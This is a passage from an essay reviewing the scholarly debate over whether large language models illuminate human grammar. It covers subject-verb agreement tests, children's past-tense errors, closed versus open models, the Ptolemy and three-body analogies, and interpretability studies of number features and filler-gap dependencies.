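Psycholinguists have long dealt with such problems by controlling their materials. Futrell and Mahowald describe agreement tests, based on Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen's 2018 study, in which the subject and the verb can each be singular or plural. Examples are "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "The key to the cabinets is on the table", and the same two sentences with the wrong verb. GPT-2 always gave the right verb the higher probability when the subject was plural, and did so in 79% of cases when the subject was singular. People get 85% right on this task.

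These sentences rule out short n-grams and the nearest-noun rule, but not the leftmost-noun rule, because "keys" comes first. An example from Kabir Ahuja and colleagues' 2025 experiment has the same limitation. They trained networks on English-like text in which every subject was right next to its verb, so agreeing with the subject and agreeing with the preceding noun fitted the text equally well. The networks then preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table". This is impressive, because they had never seen a subject separated from its verb, but "key" is also the leftmost noun.

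For large models, ordinary writing is better evidence against the leftmost-noun rule. A chatbot that made verbs agree with the leftmost noun would write "In recent years the government have raised taxes" even in American English, and would make similar mistakes in other sentences that don't open with their subject. Futrell and Mahowald note that people can now have long, fluent conversations with the leading models, which a model following this rule could not sustain. They accept that many earlier models relied on simple heuristics, but argue from both the behaviour of current models and studies of their internal workings that these models don't.

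The evidence is much weaker for small models, which are the ones relevant to the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Wilcox et al. (2025) concluded from the first BabyLM round that models can learn robust generalisations from a human-scale amount of text, but the evaluation included BLiMP.

Lupyan's *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) reports an informal experiment that supplies the human comparison missing from the debate over "Colorless green ideas". Lupyan asked people and GPT-5 to write grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible. Participants rated the two sets as about equally meaningless. One example was "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". So the inability that Kodner and colleagues saw in ChatGPT in 2023 was not a lasting limit of language models.

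Lupyan's preliminary tests complicate Piantadosi's view that the models succeed because of text prediction. Models trained only to predict text could write implausible sentences ("A cat barks at the dog") but struggled to write meaningless ones. They gained this ability after a little further training on examples that included no grammaticality judgments.

Other critics have set much stranger tests, such as asking a chatbot to draw a sentence's tree according to Minimalist syntax. Lupyan judges knowledge of grammar by use, and he calls the argument from such tests absurd because his five-year-old speaks very well but can't draw a parse tree either.

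### Birds, planes and clocks

Kodner and colleagues consider that standard insufficient because two systems can do the same thing in different ways, which philosophers call multiple realizability. Birds and planes both fly, for example, but they power their flight differently. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin (2023) use the example of two clocks that look identical from outside, one digital and one analogue. Someone who opened only the digital one would be wrong to assume that the other was digital too. In a public discussion with Piantadosi, the philosopher Rosa Cao described two students who pass the same exam, one by understanding the material and one by cheating.

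Guest and Martin's logical point is the one that Rawski and Baumont made against Piantadosi: matching behaviour doesn't establish a matching mechanism. One therefore needs other evidence that the mechanisms are similar, and Kodner and colleagues think the available evidence indicates the opposite. They name three differences:

- **Data.** The models need far more text than children do.
- **Backpropagation.** In training, a network works backwards from each error to calculate how much every parameter contributed to it, then adjusts them all. Neuroscientists doubt that brains can do this.
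- **Context window.** GPT-3 could refer back to the exact text of about 2,000 tokens, while nobody remembers the last 2,000 words verbatim.

All three differences are real, but they are weak evidence about grammar. The first two concern how a system learns, and two learners can arrive at the same grammar in different ways. The third hardly matters for an eight-word test sentence. How a model finds the right earlier word matters more. Futrell and Mahowald cite work suggesting that transformers do this roughly as people do under a leading theory of memory in sentence processing, in which cues such as "plural noun" call up the matching word.

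Futrell and Mahowald's main reply relies on the contravariance principle, an idea that Cao herself proposed with Daniel Yamins in 2021. A hard problem with many competing constraints has few solutions, so different systems that solve it should converge. Sorting a list of numbers, by contrast, is easy, and there are dozens of ways to do it. Convergence seems to have happened in vision, where networks trained to recognise objects developed layers resembling successive stages of the primate visual system. Futrell and Mahowald expect some convergence in language too.

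The linguist Philip Resnik doubts this, partly because he thinks language breaks down into separate subproblems. He points out that sharks and dolphins both hunt prey, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes. Futrell and Mahowald answer that dolphin scientists would still learn a lot if some sharks with easily examined brains turned up. No doubt they would, but that is a reason to study language models whether or not they work as we do, and Piantadosi needs a stronger claim.

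The plane analogy also helps both sides. We can't learn how a bird's muscles work by studying a plane's engine, but birds and planes both stay up because their wings push air downwards. Whether two systems share a mechanism depends on the level of description, and Kodner and colleagues chose the level at which birds and planes differ most.

### Do failures tell us more than successes?

Warstadt and Samuel Bowman argued in 2022 that a model's successes are more informative than its failures, because a success proves that at least one network can learn the task, while a failure may just mean that this network wasn't good enough. Piantadosi agreed. Kodner and colleagues argue that failures are more informative. In their view, a success proves nothing if the model could have passed the test by using shortcuts, and even on a sound test it supports only models that we already have other reasons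 to consider human-like. They say a failure does show that the model, as trained, isn't a good model of the mind. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues add that, if successes alone counted, their trigram model would be as good a model of language acquisition as BabyBERTa.

The two sides are mostly answering different questions. Warstadt and Bowman ask whether anything can learn a piece of grammar from limited data without a built-in advantage. A network that passes a sound test settles that question, however it managed to pass. Kodner and colleagues ask whether the network resembles a person, and its mistakes are often more useful for answering that.

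Piantadosi's inductive defence applies here too. If the equations of thermodynamics correctly predict how a steam engine behaves, Piantadosi argues, we reasonably believe in them more. He refers to Bayesian inference, and the formula shows what his argument needs. Let G be the hypothesis that a model has learned real agreement, L the hypothesis that it follows the leftmost noun, and D its answer on a test item:

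P(G | D) / P(L | D) = [P(D | G) / P(D | L)] · [P(G) / P(L)]

On "A niece of most senators", both hypotheses lead us to expect the right answer. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, and a correct answer doesn't change the odds, nor do a thousand correct answers to items like it. Now suppose the model correctly answers the item about the senators' niece with the skis, and that this would happen 95% of the time under G but only 5% under L. That single answer multiplies the odds in favour of G by 19. Successful prediction can therefore raise our confidence, as Piantadosi argues, but his critics are right that correct answers on much of BLiMP can't.

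The same formula applies to failures. If a model's successes raise our confidence that it works as people do, failures that people don't share must lower that confidence. Piantadosi dismisses individual failures as anecdotes because generative linguists have no working program to compare and because a slightly different network might succeed. Both are reasonable grounds for caution, but not for disregarding the failures.

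### "Feeled" and "wang"

Children's mistakes with verbs are a good test of this kind because they follow a distinctive pattern. According to Kodner and colleagues, overregularisation errors, such as "feeled" for "felt", make up 5 to 10% of productions in studies of German, English and Spanish. The opposite error, such as "wang" as the past tense of "wing" (like "sang" from "sing"), is far rarer, at under 1% for German participles, 0.2% in English and 0.01% in Spanish. Many children also get worse for a while, using "felt" correctly at first and then switching to "feeled" when they learn the -ed rule.

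Experiments with invented words show the same imbalance. In 1958 Jean Berko asked children for the past tense of made-up verbs such as "gling". *The Greedy and Recursive Search for Morphological Productivity* (2021), which Payne and Kodner co-wrote, reports that only one child in 86 said "glang". Psychologists still disagree about what this means, since "feeled" could come from a rule or from analogy with "peeled" and "healed".

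Neural networks have been part of this dispute since 1986, when David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained one to produce English past tenses. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince replied in 1988 that its errors depended too much on how frequent a pattern was, and that it went through the childlike dip only because its training data was presented in an unnatural way. Later networks were much more accurate. But Kodner and colleagues cite studies from 2019 to 2023, on English past tenses, German plurals and other inflections, in which the networks still relied too heavily on frequency, lacked the dip where children show it, or didn't reproduce the imbalance between the two kinds of error. One network from 2018 did learn to add "-ed", but it needed more than 3,000 verbs. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues note that children learn this at about three, when they know around 300 verbs.

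Kodner and colleagues infer from this record that the problem may lie in neural networks as a class. This is a fair inductive argument, of the kind Piantadosi defends. However, most of the evidence comes from small networks built to inflect words, which are quite different from an LLM trained on whole texts.

Later research has made the answer less clear. *Transformers over-extend what humans underlearn* (2025) tested transformers on a Spanish pattern in which "I do" (*hago*) shares its stem with the subjunctive (*haga*) but not with "you do" (*haces*). Nothing in the sound or meaning of the words explains the pattern. The transformers applied it to invented verbs more widely than people did.

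*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested how chatbots and people pluralize invented nouns. In English, both sometimes wrote "sungi" as the plural of "sungus" instead of the expected "sunguses". The models share at least one human error, but that error follows an irregular pattern, like "wang", and the test didn't measure how a learner's errors change with age.

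In *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), including Payne, write that the suitability of advanced networks as models of how people acquire word forms "remains uncertain". They attribute much of the confusion to inconsistent training and evaluation. Their conclusion is more cautious than the "persistent failure" Kodner and Payne had described two years earlier.

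## Can a language model be a scientific theory of language?

Kodner, Payne and Heinz argue that a language model is not a theory of language because it only predicts language, and predicting language isn't the same as explaining it. In their view, this would be true even of a network that made exactly the mistakes children make. They also object that companies publish too little about their models. Publishing more would remove only this second objection.

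### Closed models

When the reply appeared, OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture, its training data, how often the model changed or what filters were applied to its output. A linguist who repeated an experiment a few months later might unknowingly be testing a different system. Kodner, Payne and Heinz wouldn't trust a company's account of its own model any more than a used-car dealer's account of a car, and they note that LLMs have no equivalent of Carfax, which sells vehicle histories. Meta had just released the parameters of Llama 2, but with poor documentation and limited or no access to the training data.

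This objection is strongest against Piantadosi's conversations with ChatGPT, which nobody can now rerun. It hardly affects his SyntaxGym evidence, because anyone can download GPT-2.

Fully open models also already existed. In April 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of 16 models, along with the training text, the code and 154 snapshots of each model taken during training. The Allen Institute for AI has published its OLMo models in a similar way since 2024. Linguists can search the training text of such models for a test sentence, though they can't search everything a child has heard, and they can use the snapshots to find out when a model began to get agreement right.

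Companies that release a large model's parameters usually withhold its training text. Outsiders can then study how the model works, but not how much of a good answer it might have copied from that text. In 2026 Futrell and Mahowald still listed reliance on closed models among the field's weaknesses, though they think researchers can overcome it. They seem right, since the objection to closed models is a good reason to study open ones but doesn't show that an open model couldn't be a theory.

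### Fitting a law of gravity

Piantadosi's physicist fits one formula that covers two possible laws of gravity:

F(r, α) = α · (1/r) + (1 − α) · (1/r²)

At a distance of 1, the two laws give the same force, so a measurement there can't distinguish them. At a distance of 2, the formula becomes (1 + α)/4. A measured force of 0.25 means α is 0 and gravity follows the inverse-square law, while 0.5 means α is 1 and it follows the 1/r law.

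Kodner and colleagues reply that classical mechanics had supplied both candidates, in a form anyone can read, before the fitting began, and that the fit is just a tool for choosing between them. Nobody gives candidate theories to an LLM, as Piantadosi says, so Kodner and colleagues think the example doesn't apply to LLMs.

But it shouldn't matter where a theory comes from. Suppose the measured force were 0.375. Then α would be 0.5, and the formula would be an equal mixture of the two laws, a combination nobody had proposed. It would predict a force of about 0.156 at a distance of 4, and if that were also correct, the physicist would have discovered a new law by fitting a parameter. Piantadosi points out that researchers have used programs to infer laws from data for decades. However, such programs typically produce a formula that a physicist can read and apply to other cases, which an LLM's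 parameters don't provide.

Piantadosi answers that a theory can be present and yet hard to read. He rewrites his formula as

F(r, α) = (α · (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

The denominator equals r², so this is the same formula, though few readers would easily see what α does. Piantadosi thinks an LLM is like this formula, only far larger. But a little algebra turns the strange version of the formula back into the plain one, and nobody knows whether an LLM has a plain version. Until someone finds one, his claim that the theory is "certainly in there" is a prediction about future research.

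### Epicycles and the three-body problem

In a 2012 interview, Chomsky imagined replacing the physics department with a computer that analyses endless video of the view from a window. He said it would predict what happens outside better than physicists could but wouldn't give the understanding that science aims at. Kodner and colleagues agree and, like Rawski and Baumont, draw on astronomy.

Kodner and colleagues compare LLMs to Ptolemy's model of the universe and theoretical linguistics to Copernicus's. Ptolemy put the Earth at the centre and had each planet move on a small circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger circle. By adding and tuning circles, astronomers eventually fitted the observations better than Copernicus did when he put the Sun at the centre.

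Futrell and Mahowald explain that the good fit meant so little because enough epicycles can approximate any path, even a square. LLMs differ in at least one respect, because they learn some patterns much more easily than others. Piantadosi notes that a simple three-layer network can in principle approximate any computable function, but predicts text badly. He therefore treats each set of design choices as a hypothesis about the mind, which researchers can test by altering one part of a network and seeing which abilities suffer. Such comparisons can explain something, but so far they have mostly supported general principles, such as the importance of attention. Kodner and colleagues complain that these principles are too general to amount to a theory of language.

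Piantadosi also cites a 2021 study in which transformers predicted almost all the explainable variation in people's brain responses to sentences. This result would be harder to dismiss as epicycles, since nobody had trained the models to predict brain activity. But in a commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, Elliot Murphy and colleagues cite later work that traces many such matches to fragile methods and confounds such as word rate.

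In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler replaced the circles in Copernicus's model with ellipses, and the Sun-centred model then made better predictions as well. Astronomers had to accept worse predictions only for a time. Piantadosi makes the related complaint in his postscript that physicists spent $19 billion on just two instruments to test their theories, the Large Hadron Collider and the James Webb Space Telescope, while generative linguists didn't even enter SyntaxGym. Minimalist grammars don't normally supply the word probabilities that SyntaxGym uses to score models, but Futrell and Mahowald point out that linguists can add probabilities to such a grammar without much trouble.

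Kodner and colleagues also draw a comparison with the three-body problem. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force between any two bodies, but no general formula gives the later positions of three bodies that all attract one another. In 2020 Philip Breen and colleagues trained a neural network to predict those positions. Kodner and colleagues write that Piantadosi's reasoning would lead to the absurd conclusion that this network is a serious alternative to theoretical physics.

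It is absurd partly because physicists already had the theory. Breen's team calculated the training orbits from Newton's law, so the network learned to approximate what the law implied. An LLM learns from text people have written, and linguists have no agreed law from which to calculate that text. The comparison works only if generative linguists have already found the equivalent of Newton's law, which Piantadosi denies.

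Piantadosi also compares language models with hurricane models. He says that adjusting a model's assumptions until it predicts well is "as rigorous as science gets" for hurricanes, and that people object only when the subject is language. But meteorologists can explain the physics of moving air without running their model, while nobody can yet explain what an LLM has learned without running it.

### What counts as an explanation?

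Kodner and colleagues' main example is agreement. In most varieties of English, "I say she walks" is grammatical and "I say she walk" isn't. In Minimalism, a subject has features for person, number and gender, and the grammar copies them to the verb. Locality constraints, which depend on sentence structure, limit where the verb can get its features. "She" is in the same clause as "walks" and "I" isn't, so the verb takes its features from "she".

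Since copying follows structure rather than word order, the account also predicts that no language has a verb that always agrees with the third noun in the sentence. A linguist could refute this by finding such a language. An LLM that chose the correct form of every English verb would give us no reason to think such languages don't exist, especially since Wang and Ma's GPT-2 learned a word-counting rule quite well. Kodner and colleagues use the same three ingredients (hierarchical structure, features and locality) to explain Principle A, so a few assumptions account for facts that look unrelated.

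This is an advantage, but the third-noun prediction is weak evidence for Minimalism in particular. Any theory in which phrases nest makes the same prediction, and so does a theory in which people are bad at counting words as they talk.

Piantadosi thinks that his critics will accept a theory only if people can grasp it intuitively, and that some phenomena may never have such a theory. No simple theory explains why IBM's shares have a particular price or why an oxygen molecule hits a particular spot on his eyeball, and language might be like that. He adds that quantum mechanics is also unintuitive, but physicists still use it.

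Quantum mechanics is a poor example for Piantadosi. Although it is strange, physicists can write down its equations and work out what follows from them, and LLMs lack that sort of interpretability. The oxygen molecule is a better example, though it also shows that a system can be very complicated in detail and still follow simple laws. Nobody can explain one molecule's path, but a gas's pressure and temperature are related in a simple way. Verb agreement works in much the same way for millions of speakers, so it looks more like pressure than like one molecule's path.

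Futrell and Mahowald, who share much of Piantadosi's enthusiasm for the models, reject this pessimism. They also find it in AI research, as in Geoffrey Hinton's remark that if simple rules could tell whether an image contained a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. They want linguists to help show that researchers can explain complex behaviour.

Piantadosi's better argument is that generative explanations leave their own basic principles unexplained. Robert Berwick and Chomsky explain human language by an operation called Merge, which combines two elements into one unordered unit. To explain why humans have Merge, they say it is the simplest possible operation. Piantadosi asks why it should be simpler than other basic systems that can compute anything, such as cellular automata, and says they give no answer. He adds that no theory explains how the brain encodes such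 principles, let alone how genes do.

Generative linguistics' lack of a link to the brain is less damaging than Piantadosi suggests. Gregor Mendel explained how peas inherit their traits without knowing anything about DNA. Piantadosi defends LLMs by pointing out that Newton's laws don't explain why they hold, and he can't deny generative linguists the same defence. But Newton's laws had passed many quantitative tests, whereas "simplest" means little until someone says how to measure simplicity.

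He also argues that some generative explanations are probably wrong, such as those for island restrictions. Linguists outside the generative tradition explain these restrictions by word frequency, memory limits, or what a speaker wants to emphasise. In their commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, Jeffrey Lidz and Katherine Howitt reply that the same restrictions appear in sentences that look nothing alike. "What did the engineers ignore the claim that humans need?" is bad, and so is "It is syntax that engineers ignore the claim that humans need." The restrictions also appear in comparatives and in unrelated languages. Lidz and Howitt report that LLMs fail to generalise in this way, and even treat evidence of islands in one construction as evidence against them in another.

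Their examples are a serious problem for the view that children learn islands one construction at a time from the sentences they hear, but less of a problem for an account based on memory limits, because those limits would affect all these sentences in every language.

### Looking inside the models

In 2023 Kodner and colleagues wrote that researchers could no longer examine the newest LLMs, and that it was hard to connect a model's parameters to its behaviour even when all of them were available. Researchers have since got better at making that connection in models whose parameters they can access.

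Probing, an older method, trains a small classifier to read a property such as singular or plural from a network's internal state. If the classifier succeeds, the internal state contains that information, but the network may not use it. Causal methods test whether it does by changing the internal state and observing the effect on the output.

In another commentary on Futrell and Mahowald, the philosopher Raphaël Millière describes how this works for agreement. Researchers write down the algorithm they think the model follows, with a variable for the subject's number. They run the model on "The key to the cabinets" and "The keys to the cabinets", then copy a small part of the internal state from the plural run into the singular one. If that part encodes the subject's number, the model should now prefer "are" to "is". The researchers repeat this on many sentences and count how often the output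 changes as their algorithm predicts.

In 2025, Jannik Brinkmann and colleagues used causal methods to study Llama 3 and Aya 23, two models whose parameters are public. They split the models' internal states into separate features and found that features for number, gender and tense were often shared by many languages. When they removed the shared features, the accuracy of classifiers that identified these properties from the models fell nearly to chance across languages. So these models learned something like the number feature in Kodner and colleagues' account of agreement without anyone building it in.

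Sasha Boguraev, Christopher Potts and Mahowald studied filler-gap dependencies in language models the same year. These dependencies link a phrase to an empty position later in the sentence, as "what" is linked to the object of "buy" in "What did she buy?" Linguists have long argued that questions, relative clauses and several other constructions share this mechanism. The researchers found a part of the models' internal state that controlled the dependency in one construction, and the same intervention also worked on others. How well it carried over depended partly on the construction's frequency and the kind of phrase being linked, which standard theories wouldn't predict.

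Such results need careful interpretation. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that researchers can make almost any network appear to follow almost any algorithm if they may use an arbitrarily complicated mapping between the two. They got a perfect score for the match between an algorithm and a language model with random parameters, even though the model couldn't do the task. Millière proposes allowing only fairly simple mappings and requiring that the algorithm also predict what happens in new kinds of sentence. Futrell and Mahowald expect less tidy answers than he does, since brains and networks both spread their computations over many units.

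Language models aren't permanently opaque, but the findings so far explain particular abilities, not a whole model. Researchers also describe these findings in linguists' vocabulary. Futrell and Mahowald think this is unavoidable, and borrow an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Aliens who knew the position of every atom could predict that a person would walk to a coffee shop, but without the idea that people want things, they would miss something simple and true. An account of subject-verb agreement that listed the relevant circuits without mentioning grammatical subjects would likewise miss something. If Futrell and Mahowald are right, the theory is what researchers say about the model, and Piantadosi was wrong to identify it with the model itself.

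### Do the models need linguists?

Finally, Kodner and colleagues argue that testing LLMs' grammar would be "dead in the water" without linguistic theory. People can hear that "I love herself" is wrong, but Kodner and colleagues write that without Chomsky's work there would be no Principle A to test. They argue that researchers who search a network for hierarchical structure also depend on linguistic theory.

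Futrell and Mahowald accept most of this. They list their own experiments on case marking, filler-gap dependencies and other topics, and write that none would have been possible without linguistics. But that doesn't imply that the experiments needed generative linguistics in particular, because researchers can use sentences that generative linguists discovered, such as islands, without accepting the generative explanation of them.

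The generative linguist Cristiano Chesi took up the question in *Is it the end of (generative) linguistics as we know it?* (*Italian Journal of Linguistics*, 2025). He called Piantadosi's dismissal of Chomsky's approach ruthless but thought that generative linguists deserved it. He urged them to formalise their theories completely and agree on a standard set of crucial data for testing them. He also warned that computational and experimental researchers who ignore formal theory will struggle to explain anything. Hao replied in the same exchange that the crisis in generative linguistics has little to do with rigour. Hao thinks that language model research has succeeded partly for social reasons, and that generative linguists need to give outsiders a stake in the field's success.

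Chesi's proposal would largely answer Piantadosi's complaint about SyntaxGym. LI-Adger, the collection of sentences that Kodner's group used in 2023, could serve as the test set. But the group tested only language models on it, and Piantadosi wants to see how a generative grammar scores.

Heinz and Rawski's commentary, part of the *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* debate on Futrell and Mahowald's article, covers more than the dispute over learning biases. The article opens with Norm, a theoretical linguist, and Claudette, an engineer, planning lunch. Heinz and Rawski say that the middle ground it offers is an illusion and that "Norm is on the menu". They find it incoherent to dismiss restrictive formal theories as dogma while insisting that linguistic structure is real. They also object that the article leaves out thirty years of generative work that uses ideas from neural networks, such as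 Optimality Theory, in which ranked, conflicting constraints determine a word's form. They write that LLMs have revealed virtually no new phenomena and explained nothing of theoretical importance, and will remain a "scientific embarrassment" until they do.

Futrell and Mahowald answer that they have no interest in eating Norm. They say that the linguistics literature contains the best account anyone has of what speakers know, and that LLMs don't replace it. As examples of discoveries, they cite the models' learning biases, such as the one for keeping related words close together. These biases seem to match real properties of human languages that linguists had not known or not emphasised. The list is modest, and in saying that linguists had not emphasised some of these properties, Futrell and Mahowald concede part of Heinz and Rawski's point. But physicists didn't get the idea of entropy from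 pure theory either. Futrell and Mahowald recount that it grew out of Sadi Carnot's attempt in 1824 to understand steam engines, which were built with little help from theoretical physics.

McCoy, whose experiments with Griffiths gave networks a bias towards certain languages, argued in the same debate that LLMs and generative theories are compatible. A network might produce grammatical sentences *because* it has learned the structures that generative linguists describe. Futrell and Mahowald agree this is possible, and say it would be a striking victory for generative linguistics if a learner with few built-in biases arrived at those structures. But they don't think the models' success alone supports the generative approach, because generative linguists, unlike the researchers who built neural networks in the 1980s, could not say they had always known LLMs would work.

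McCoy's possibility weakens Piantadosi's claim that the models almost certainly don't work the way Chomsky's approach describes. The evidence doesn't yet settle the matter. Brinkmann's shared number features and Boguraev's shared filler-gap mechanism both fit a generative grammar, but many rival theories also include grammatical number and treat questions and relative clauses alike. A more telling experiment would look for something only one of the theories predicts, such as a step that copies features from subject to verb.
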